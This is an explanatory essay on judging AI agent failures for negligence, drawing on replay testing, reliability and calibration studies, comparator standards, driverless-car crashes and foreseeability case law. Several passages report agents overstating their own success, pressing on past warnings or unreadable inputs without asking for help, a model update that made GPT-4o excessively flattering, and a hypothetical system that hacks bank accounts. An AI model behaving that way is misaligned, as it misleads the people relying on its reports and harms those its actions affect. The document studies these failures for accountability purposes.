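| The agent finds the urgency mark in 0 runs, and in 0 with better instructions and tools. Nothing on the page suggests that a mark is missing. | Lack of ability |
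| It finds the mark in 120 runs, and in 130 with better instructions and tools. | Unreliable ability |
| It finds the mark in 14 runs, but in 192 with an instruction to open every letter. | Propensity |
| It finds the mark in 0 runs in either set-up. The page is visibly blurred, but the agent cancels in 197 runs without asking for help. | Failure to recognise or report a limit |

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or adjusting the model's internal workings can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it. An agent that goes from 14 to 192 after one added sentence already had the ability. Measuring ability alone would have given the hospital the wrong forecast, because the agent scores well whenever a tester asks it to open the letter. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that predictions of a system's performance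 improve when they account for its propensities as well as its capabilities.

When an agent succeeds only some of the time, there is no natural cutoff for counting it as able to do the task. A success rate of 94% may be ample for sorting newsletters and much too low for cancer referrals. Someone has to decide how reliable the agent must be for the task, preferably before the replays, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a threshold that supports the verdict one prefers.

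A system that lacks an ability often also fails to recognise or report that limit, and this second failure can make the lack of ability no longer an excuse. The blurred scan explains why the agent didn't see the mark, but not why it cancelled anyway. A clerk who can't read a letter can still see that she can't read it. So the reviewer should run the test again, this time checking only whether the agent can notice a bad page. If the agent stops and asks in 185 of 200 runs when instructed to, it could recognise the problem but tended to continue anyway. If it still cancels nearly every time, it can't tell a bad page from a good one, and asking it to be careful will not help.

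### From one run to a million

A much better agent might make a harmful mistake only once in 1,000 actions. Replaying a typical action 200 times would then have an 82% chance of showing no mistake, and the reviewer would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing one. A national booking service that used this agent for a million actions a year should still expect about 1,000 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the yearly total will rarely fall outside 940 to 1,060.

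Each of these mistakes, taken separately, may look like bad luck, because the agent nearly always gets such things right. But the people who deployed it faced a near certainty of about a thousand mistakes, even though they could not tell which patients would suffer. The choice to judge may therefore be the decision to deploy the agent rather than any single run. A thousand misdirected newsletters would be easy to defend, but a thousand delayed cancer referrals would need a strong justification, including an account of why nobody checked the cancellations.

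Small error rates also accumulate within a single job. If each action fails once in 1,000 attempts, a fifty-action task will contain at least one failure about 5% of the time.

### How consistent agents are

Current AI agents can do much more than they do consistently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, though results can still vary because of rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers.

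Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most models performed well when the researchers injected faults into their tools, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. A reviewer who paraphrases the original prompt may therefore not be testing what the system could have done with the original wording.

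A developer can advertise an agent's peak ability while a hospital using it finds it unreliable. If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving a task at least once in five tries, but only an 8% chance of solving it all five times. A demonstration that keeps the best of five attempts will look almost perfect, even though the hospital gets only one attempt per patient.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models tend to make the same mistake repeatedly or different mistakes each time. They split error into two parts:

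error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, a pull towards a particular wrong result, and variance is the scatter between attempts. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the success rate is *p*, the average squared error is 1 − *p*. The bias term is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so scatter makes up a share *p* of the error. That share is 94% for the agent that succeeded in 188 of 200 replays and 6% for one that succeeded in 12 of 200. Mostly scattered error suggests unreliable ability, while mostly consistent error suggests a missing ability or a settled propensity. The split is more informative when there are more than two possible outcomes, because it distinguishes an agent that always cancels the same wrong patient from one that picks a different patient each time.

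Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, generally taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from scatter across samples. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the scatter, but an agent can't average over an action it has already taken, such as cancelling an appointment.

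The study can measure bias only when the correct answer is known, and it did not test why longer attempts are less consistent. Its models date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken even the most recent ones in Rabanser and colleagues' sample. Neither study can provide the success rate of the agent under review, but both give good reason to doubt any conclusion drawn from one run, especially on a long job.

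### Whether systems know what they cannot do

An agent that knew its limits could stop before doing harm. Researchers test whether a system knows its limits by asking how likely it is to succeed at a task. It is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance. It also needs to discriminate, by giving lower chances to the tasks it will fail.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. The researchers then offered the models a series of work contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, choosing the tasks so that each model could do about half. The models'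 choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so their apparent recklessness came mostly from bad forecasts rather than a preference for risk. Several models learned to turn down more work after failing, and others hardly changed.

Models remain overconfident even when they review finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and other agents built on the same models reviewed the results. The reviewing agents predicted 73% success for GPT-5.2-Codex against an actual 35%, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro against 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 27%. Asking them to look for bugs first brought their estimates closer to the actual rates. With GPT-5.2-Codex, though, it lowered confidence in good and bad work alike, so the estimates were no more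 useful for deciding which work to distrust.

More recent figures are similar. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. The best calibrated, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on the easier set of tasks and 15 on the harder. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41 points. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but on the general assistant tasks the models got no better at identifying which tasks they would fail. Identifying individual failures matters more to a hospital, because staff can't tell from an accurate 3% error rate which three patients in a hundred to check.

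Liu and colleagues tested whether models stop when they should, which is a separate matter from the confidence they state. They gave 17 models paired tasks. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but in only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some failures closely resemble the hospital's. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

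In the tasks where the warning appeared only after work had begun, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the warning to the agent. This counts against excusing those failures for lack of information. It does not show that the agents could have stopped, since they may not have recognized what the warning meant. Liu and colleagues also ran each task only once per model, so their results can't distinguish an agent that always continues after a warning from one that does so occasionally. Repeated runs with an explicit instruction to stop at any warning would help settle both points.

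### How the tests can mislead

Weak testing makes a system look less able than it is. The tester may write a poor prompt, withhold a tool, or mark correct answers as wrong. Rabanser and colleagues drew their airline tasks from a set of 50. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50, and measured accuracy rose significantly once Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. Testers who report that a system couldn't do something should therefore list what they tried, and the party harmed by the finding should have a chance to try something better.

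Unrepresentative tests can err in the other direction. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether someone can spot forged Ming vases by showing him only Yuan ones. His score is useful only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Similarly, a developer that tests its agent on clean letters may accurately report 99% for those letters, but the score may not hold for others. That may be why the replays don't match the earlier results.

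Replays may also lack something from the day of the incident, such as earlier messages in the same session, a slow server, or a diary that other staff were editing. The reviewer can check for this by seeing whether the original set-up ever reproduces the failure. If all 200 replays go well, either the failure is rare, probably below 1.5%, or the replay has left out whatever caused it. The reviewer should look for a missing condition before attributing the incident to chance. A model may also behave differently when the replay looks like a test.

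Sometimes the original system is no longer available to test. Ezell and colleagues recount that on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Anyone who replayed a March incident on 26 April would have tested a noticeably different system with the same name. A newer version's success or failure at reading the fax does not show whether the old one could have read it. Earlier test results and surviving logs may still support a conclusion. Without them, the reviewer should record the agent's ability as unknown rather than conclude that it was unable.

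## Choosing whom to compare the system with

A reviewer can replay an incident to establish that the scheduling agent misses the urgency mark on 3 in every 100 faxed referrals, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the agent is compared with. That choice alone can decide a case. Suppose the reviewer has the following figures, invented for this example, for the 200 urgent faxes that reach the hospital each month.

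| Comparator | Misses per 200 faxes | Does the agent, with 6 misses, do at least as well? |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable clerk with enough time for the job | 7 | Yes |
| An expert, such as a specialist cancer-referral nurse | 3 | No |
| The average of comparable AI agents | 8 | Yes |
| The best available AI agent | 2 | No |
| All clerks and agents pooled, with clerks reading three-quarters of the faxes | 9.5 | Yes |

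The pooled figure depends on the assumption that clerks as a whole miss 10, as the hospital's own clerks did. They do worse than the reasonable clerk because some of them skim.

### The case for each comparator

The argument for comparing an AI system with a reasonable human is that AI systems are taking over work for which people have already set the norm. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) asks how society governs the human behaviour that AI models imitate, and argues that the reasonable person standard in American law is a useful guide for AI too. The standard also gives hospital patients an assurance that they will not get worse care because a hospital replaced a careful clerk with software.

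Claims that a system beats "human performance" often fail to distinguish a reasonable person from an average one. For this reason, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles*, an analysis of insurance claims against the driverless taxi company Waymo, compares the company's cars both with human drivers in general and with drivers of newer cars that have better safety technology.

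When a system does an expert's job, it is natural to compare it with an expert. English courts judge a doctor by the Bolam test, under which treatment is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports it and that opinion withstands logical analysis. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce expects the standard for professionals using AI to depend on the profession, the task and the situation. If the hospital's agent replaced a specialist nurse, misses rose from three a month to six, and patients can fairly complain even though an ordinary clerk would have missed seven. The agent's newness does not lower the standard, just as inexperience did not lower it for the learner driver.

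Comparable AI systems are better evidence of what the technology can realistically do. However, Diamantis (2025) points out in *Reasonable AI* that there are often too few of them to give a meaningful baseline. They may also run on the same underlying model and share its blind spots, in which case their average performance would reflect the same faults.

Courts have long been wary of letting an industry set its own standard. In *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, a tug owner lost barges in a storm that a radio receiver would have warned of. The court held the owner liable even though most tug companies did not supply receivers. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions and found that courts almost never treat compliance with an industry standard as conclusive, and rarely treat non-compliance as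 enough by itself. They expect AI standards to serve mainly as evidence, because organisations are writing them before anyone has much experience of accidents.

A fair comparator is the best system that the hospital could reasonably have bought and installed by the date of the incident. Using the best system available anywhere would be too harsh as a general standard. Every developer but one would be in breach, and a hospital that chose well in January could be negligent in February because a rival developer released an update. The system that reads faxes best may also be worse at something else, such as noticing that a patient has died. The best available system is still useful as evidence against a buyer, because it shows that better performance was possible. If an agent that misses two faxes costs the same as one that misses six, the hospital should explain its choice.

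### Reasonable computers and reasonable algorithms

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes that courts change what they compare machines with as machines improve. At first, courts would compare a machine with a reasonable person. A supplier that showed its machine was safer than that person would be liable only for negligence, not under the strict liability that Abbott thinks would otherwise apply. The court would look at what the machine did rather than how the supplier designed it.

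Once machines are safer than people and practical to substitute for them, Abbott would reverse the comparison and judge people by what a computer would have done. Abbott argues that everyone is as clumsy as the man in Holmes's example when compared with the reasonable computer. People could still drive, but they would do so at their own peril, and doing their best would no longer be a defence. Later, courts would compare computers with other computers.

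This follows from Holmes's reasoning as a rule about who pays, but it can't serve as a rule about blame. A driver who reacted as fast as humanly possible could not have done otherwise, so an incident reviewer who adopted the rule would be criticising the driver for the limits of the human nervous system.

Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, another legal scholar, is concerned that the law treats the same wrong diagnosis very differently depending on whether a doctor or an algorithm made it. This is because the law has traditionally regarded algorithms as mere tools. She concludes that the idea of reasonableness generally works for self-learning algorithms. She proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions, and she intends it not to discourage useful technology.

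Such allowances could hold the scheduling agent to a stricter or a looser standard than a clerk. A clerk's attention flags by the 190th letter of the day, an excuse that doesn't apply to the agent. But a clerk may guess what a doctor's scribble in the margin means when the agent can't. Allowing for that weakness seems fair to the agent's developer if the developer disclosed it, but it doesn't help the patient unless the hospital has someone else read the scribbles.

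### Working out the pooled rate

Diamantis thinks that comparing AI only with reasonable people sets the bar too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Under his rule, an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for everyone, human and AI, who does the same kind of thing:

pooled rate = (human accidents + AI accidents) / (human miles + AI miles)

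Suppose human drivers have 3 accidents per million miles and drive 900 million miles, while AI systems have 1.5 per million and drive 100 million. Together they have 2,700 + 150 = 2,850 accidents in 1,000 million miles, an average of 2.85 per million. A system that has 2.5 accidents per million miles passes because it is below that average.

Some years later, people and AI systems drive 500 million miles each, at the same accident rates as before. Together they have 1,500 + 750 = 2,250 accidents, or 2.25 per million miles, so the system with 2.5 now fails although its driving hasn't changed. If AI's share of the miles is *s*, the pooled rate is 3 − 1.5*s*, so the system fails once AI does more than a third of the driving.

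Diamantis counts this rising standard as an advantage and says the rule encourages firms to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those. That is right if a new system replaces human drivers and other AI systems in proportion to how much each drives. Otherwise, the rule can discourage firms from releasing a system that would reduce accidents, or encourage them to release one that would increase them. The system with 2.5 accidents per million miles prevents 50 accidents in every 100 million miles if it replaces only human drivers, even in the year it fails the test. It adds 100 if it replaces only other AI systems, even in the year it passes.

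The rule can also be more lenient than it looks. While people still do most of the work, the pooled rate is close to the human average, which includes drunk drivers and clerks who skim. That is why it is the easiest standard to meet in the hospital's table, below even the reasonable-clerk standard. Diamantis's objection to human standards therefore also applies to his own rule while the systems are new.

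A small difference in accident rates can also decide whether a firm is liable for all the accidents its system causes or for none. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that a firm whose system beats the baseline would not be liable even if the system malfunctioned and killed someone. A firm whose system did worse would be liable for the accidents it caused. With a pooled rate of 2.85 accidents per million miles, a firm with 284 accidents in 100 million miles would pay for none of them, and a firm with 286 would pay for them all.

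Few new systems will have driven enough miles for a court to tell these firms apart. A system with a true rate of 2.5 accidents per million miles should have 25 accidents over 10 million miles, but chance could easily produce anything from 16 to 35, or between 1.6 and 3.5 per million. The system would have to drive about 80 million miles before the margin of error was smaller than the gap between 2.5 and 2.85.

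Someone must also decide which miles to pool. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles and found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. On those figures, Waymo would pass a comparison with human drivers if a court pooled all the cities, but might fail if the court considered only Austin.

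### Good averages and single failures

An accident rate is a fair way to judge the decision to put a system on the road, but a poor way to judge a particular accident, because a system can be safer than people on average and still fail where any person would have succeeded. Suppose a system has 150 accidents over a distance in which human drivers would have had 300, and an attentive person would have avoided 30 of the 150. If liability depended only on the accident rate, the victims of those 30 accidents would get no compensation, and the developer would have little legal reason to fix the fault, even if the repair were cheap.

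A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a failure of this kind. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet and reached about 7 mph.

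The impact and the dragging should be judged separately. Cruise stressed that the other car had launched the woman directly in front of its taxi, which braked hard. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, argued that the taxi should have responded sooner to the collision in the next lane. So the impact may be excusable by the standard of an ordinary driver but still open to criticism by the standard of a very careful one.

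The dragging is much harder to defend. Cruise told regulators that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on. It also found that one of the taxi's side cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. Fleet averages are not relevant to that part of the incident. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software behaved after a collision.

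The dispute over Waymo's collision in Santa Monica depends on how the driver we compare the system with would have been driving before the danger appeared. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near her school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US federal accident investigator, gives the speed as 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The girl had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

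Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. It adds that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, that collision would have had more than five times the energy. Both figures come from the company whose car hit the child, but Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter article by a supporter of driverless cars, considers the claim almost certainly true.

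The article then sets out Koopman's objection that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before any child ran out, because the scene gave enough warning. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened its own investigation and noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Waymo's modelled driver is in "this same situation", which appears to mean that the driver is already travelling at 17 mph.

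A rough calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. As the taxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph, the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253, more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. So if Waymo's figures are right, and the girl had run out when the taxi was the same distance away, a taxi doing 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her. Waymo's modelled human driver, approaching at 17 mph, hits her at 14 mph, a fall of only 17² − 14² = 93. The same driver would have stopped in time if approaching at a little under 10 mph, or slightly faster, because a slower car covers less distance while its driver reacts.

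*Better Than Whom?* also gives the case against Koopman's comparator. Professional drivers disagree about how slowly to pass a school, so the standard may be settled only after a crash, when it is easy to say the car should have been slower. Explanations that regulators accept after one incident tend to become rules. Every delay in deployment also leaves more driving to people who may be drunk or tired. Changing Lanes argues that the hindsight objection fails in the Santa Monica case, where any experienced driver would have recognised the cues in advance. The article proposes firm rules for places such as school zones and a commitment from regulators not to infer fault from a bad outcome elsewhere.

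That seems the better view, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo was at fault, because 17 mph was already well under the limit. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account in March, and investigators still need evidence of how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* cites Waymo's own figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million miles. That overall record is good evidence for letting the taxis operate, but it is almost no help in judging the right speed on 24th Street that morning.

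### The careful and competent driver in British law

The UK Parliament has adopted a comparator much like Koopman's. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act governs whether a vehicle may use the roads, but a court hearing a compensation claim would still apply the ordinary law.

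The government's draft, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes safety "equivalent to" the careful and competent standard, although ministers could have asked for more. They argue that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same one, and that asking for more would delay the benefits of automated vehicles. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines. Others said it is already above the level of the average driver, who may be competent but is not always careful.

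The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Too few driverless vehicles operate in Britain to produce statistically significant results. Safety also varies between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably, and collision figures for a vehicle become available only after it is authorised.

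The draft contains ten principles, most of them about behaviour. Vehicles should predict hazards as well as react to them, and should interact safely with the people most at risk, including children. Under those two principles, excellent braking would not be a complete defence in a case like Santa Monica. Vehicles should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so a good average safety record would not excuse a system that endangered cyclists. Any human driving data that developers use for comparison should represent unimpaired, undistracted drivers who follow the rules. The department adds that officials could use the behaviours in the principles to help judge a collision after deployment and decide on penalties.

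The phrase "careful and competent" is still vague, as members of the public told the department's researchers, and one suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority uses a more precise definition in its own assessments: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The principles are not yet in force. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' trade body, reports that the government plans to put a final statement before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve the statement before the Secretary of State can authorise any vehicle under the Act. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a letter to a parliamentary committee.

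### When failing to use AI is negligent

If AI becomes good enough, people may be at fault for working without it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's three examples of this. A radiologist doesn't use an extremely effective, reasonably priced system for finding tumours. An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could ever check. A solicitor doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large number of documents.

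Abbott was in the expert group that Lavy and colleagues consulted when drafting the taskforce's statement, but the statement doesn't go as far as his article. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce would ask whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context. The comparison is still with a person, who now has a better tool. A radiologist who misses a tumour is not negligent merely because a computer would have found it. The patient has to show that a competent radiologist would have used the computer.

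Clyde & Co explains that the Bolam test would protect a radiologist who works without AI if a responsible body of colleagues does the same, unless their reasons don't withstand logical analysis. That exception will matter more as the systems improve. Abbott cites an American precedent, *Helling v Carey* (1974), in which following their profession's usual practice did not excuse ophthalmologists for failing to test for glaucoma. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, think it is not yet clear how the standard will develop when some professionals have far more money and support for AI than others. A small clinic that can't afford a system is in a different position from a teaching hospital that bought one but doesn't use it.

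Using the system isn't enough either, because the taskforce still expects the professional to oversee its output. Clyde & Co acknowledges that this expectation is awkward when the system is more accurate than the person checking it. A radiologist who overrules a correct result may be as exposed to liability as one who accepts a wrong one. In either case, a note of the reasons will be important evidence.

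Patients may find it harder to prove causation than breach. Suppose a hospital unreasonably keeps its clerks, who miss 10 urgent faxes a month, when it could have bought an agent that misses 6. If the agent's 6 misses would all have been among the same 10 faxes, it would have caught the other 4, so the hospital's choice harms four patients a month. But with no other evidence, each of the ten patients has only a 40% chance of being one of those four. All ten would lose, because a claimant must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the breach.

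Testing each letter could separate the four from the six. If the agent finds the urgency mark on one patient's fax in 188 of 200 runs, that patient has strong evidence that the agent would have prevented the delay. The test has to use a version of the agent that was on sale at the time, since the hospital could not have bought a later one.

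## Judging whether the harm was foreseeable

Even a very careful clerk can guard only against risks she has some reason to expect. A negligence claim requires harm of a foreseeable kind, so much depends on what counts as a "kind". Almost any accident will look predictable in a loose enough description and like a freak event in a fully detailed one.

### The kind of harm and the path to it

Helen Palsgraf was waiting on the platform with a ticket to Rockaway Beach when two men ran to catch a moving train. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that one guard reached out to help the second man aboard while another pushed him from behind, and a small package fell on the rails. The package contained fireworks, which exploded. The explosion knocked down some scales, which hit Palsgraf, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad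 Company*.

She won in two courts but lost in New York's highest. Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper would have warned even the most cautious person of danger to someone elsewhere in the station. In his view, any carelessness with the man's package was not carelessness towards her. The legal researcher Cecil Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that Judge Andrews, who dissented, thought people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that foreseeability matters later, when a jury decides which consequences a careless defendant should fairly pay for.

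Palsgraf's case was about who was at risk, while a case from New South Wales was about the type of damage. The crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into the water about 600 feet from a wharf. Molten metal from welding on the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the blaze damaged the wharf and two ships. Open Casebook's *Wagon Mound No. 1* quotes the trial judge's finding that the ship's operator did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the oil would burn on water.

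The wharf's owner won at first, but the Privy Council, the London court that heard the final appeal, reversed the decision in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). It held that a careless defendant is liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The operator had been careless with the oil, but it was not liable for the fire because it had no reason to expect one.

The defendant in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) hoped for the same result. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. The younger boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion.

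The Scottish courts rejected his claim for that reason, but the House of Lords allowed it. Lord Reid said the lamp was "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". The workmen should have foreseen that a boy might burn himself with a lamp, as this boy did. They did not have to foresee how it would happen or how bad the burns would be.

### Broad and narrow descriptions

The Post Office lost because the judges described the harm broadly. The commentary *Remoteness of Damages* recounts that its lawyer conceded that minor burns were foreseeable, but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything one would expect of a small naked light. Lord Jenkins thought this distinction between burning and explosion was too fine. On the lawyer's argument, a boy could recover damages if he spilled burning paraffin on his clothes, but not if the lamp exploded in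 his face.

Nine months later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the Court of Appeal accepted a narrow description of the harm. A factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Someone knocked the bath's asbestos cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people nearby, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Later experiments showed that great heat made the cover release water, which turned to steam.

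Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. Everyone knew that an object falling into the bath could splash someone, he said, and this was just a bigger splash. The judges replied that a chemical eruption was a different kind of accident. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over 20 years, and no one had reason to suspect them. (Producers who face strict liability sometimes have a similar defence, that the science of the day could not have revealed the defect.)

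The two decisions may not be consistent. Doughty's case looks like that of the boy in Edinburgh if the source of danger in the factory was the liquid, which everyone knew was dangerous, but not if it was the cover, which nobody knew was dangerous. One way to choose a description is to ask what precaution a reasonable person would have taken against the risk they could see, and whether it would also have protected against what happened. Leaving one workman at the tent would have prevented both an ordinary burn and the explosion. Keeping people a step back from the bath would have protected them from a splash, which would have reached only about a foot, but not from the eruption. The test doesn't fully explain *Doughty*, since taking care not to knock the cover in would have prevented both the splash and the eruption. The judges answered that, given what anyone knew then, the factory could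 have put the cover in on purpose without being negligent.

The test works well in the case of the hospital that ignored the developer's March letter about missed urgency marks. Suppose the agent missed this patient's mark because a crease ran through the word "urgent". The letter didn't mention creases, but a clerk reading the faxes would have caught the mark, so the hospital should have foreseen harm of this kind. Now suppose the agent read the mark correctly but cancelled the appointment because a software update had swapped two patients' records. The patient suffers the same delay, but the letter gave no warning of swapped records, and checking the faxes would not have revealed the swap.

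### When nobody can predict the system

Some legal scholars, several of whom Abungu summarises, think that modern AI makes this approach unworkable. Yavar Bathaee argues that AI models find patterns and solutions that no human could anticipate, and asks how a reasonable person could foresee what the system's own builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can forecast every way a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or precautions would be enough.

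Others reply that a known tendency to behave unpredictably is itself a foreseeable risk. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, and Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks it is enough for the category of harm to be foreseeable. Lord Reid's remark about the lamp supports them. The developer of the scheduling agent can predict that it will misread some faxes, though not which ones, and that a patient whose referral goes unnoticed may come to harm.

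This reply can make too many harms count as foreseeable. The trial judge in *Doughty* used a version of it, reasoning that everyone knew some substances would explode in such heat, so the factory had to keep out anything that might be one of them. Lord Justice Diplock objected that the factory would then be liable for any explosion, however carefully it chose what went into the furnace, and that this would be strict liability under another name. The same objection applies to the argument that every harm AI does is foreseeable because AI is unpredictable.

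The reply succeeds when there is evidence of a particular kind of failure and a particular kind of harm. The factory had the reassurance of two decades of uneventful use, but a hospital that buys an AI agent today usually has evidence of possible failure, including measured error rates and research showing that agents overestimate their own success. The excuse weakens as such evidence accumulates. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, proposes that deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and argues that after enough reports of the same failure, other developers could no longer claim they didn't know about it. That seems right for systems that share a model or a method, but a report about one company's chatbot may reveal very little about another company's scheduling agent.

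Reviewers should also be careful about whose foresight they are judging. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who told an AI system to make money, after which the system hacked into bank accounts. On average, participants rated the system's ability to foresee the outcome at 67.9 out of 100 and the user's at 38.1. In a version where the user had ordered the hacking, a separate group gave the system 51.9 and the user 81. These ratings make sense if participants were responding to who chose the method. But an AI system can't be liable, and its developer may have foreseen the harm just as well, however much foresight people attribute to the system.

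### Abungu's proposal

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created. He calls their decisions about what to specify in a design and what to leave out "abstraction choices". A developer who trains a large neural network specifies a goal, such as accuracy, but not how the network should reach it. Developers often reject simpler, more transparent models because those models perform worse.

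Abungu answers the objection that opacity comes from the technology rather than from anyone's choice by arguing that choices that are less narrowly technical could reduce it significantly. He is too optimistic about some tasks. No simple decision tree could read a doctor's letter and rearrange a clinic, so the alternative to an opaque agent may have been no agent. But using an opaque agent for that job is still a choice, and the developer and the hospital can fairly be asked to defend it. Abungu also rejects industry custom as a defence, as the court did in *The T. J. Hooper*.

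His legal proposal depends on where American courts consider foreseeability.

| Stage | Who usually decides | What must be foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: did the defendant have to take care? | Judge | It varies by state, from nothing at all to the claimant's particular injury |
| Breach: did the defendant take enough care? | Jury | A risk likely and serious enough to call for precautions, but not the exact injury |
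| Proximate cause: is the injury closely enough connected to the breach? | Jury | An injury of the same general nature as the risk |

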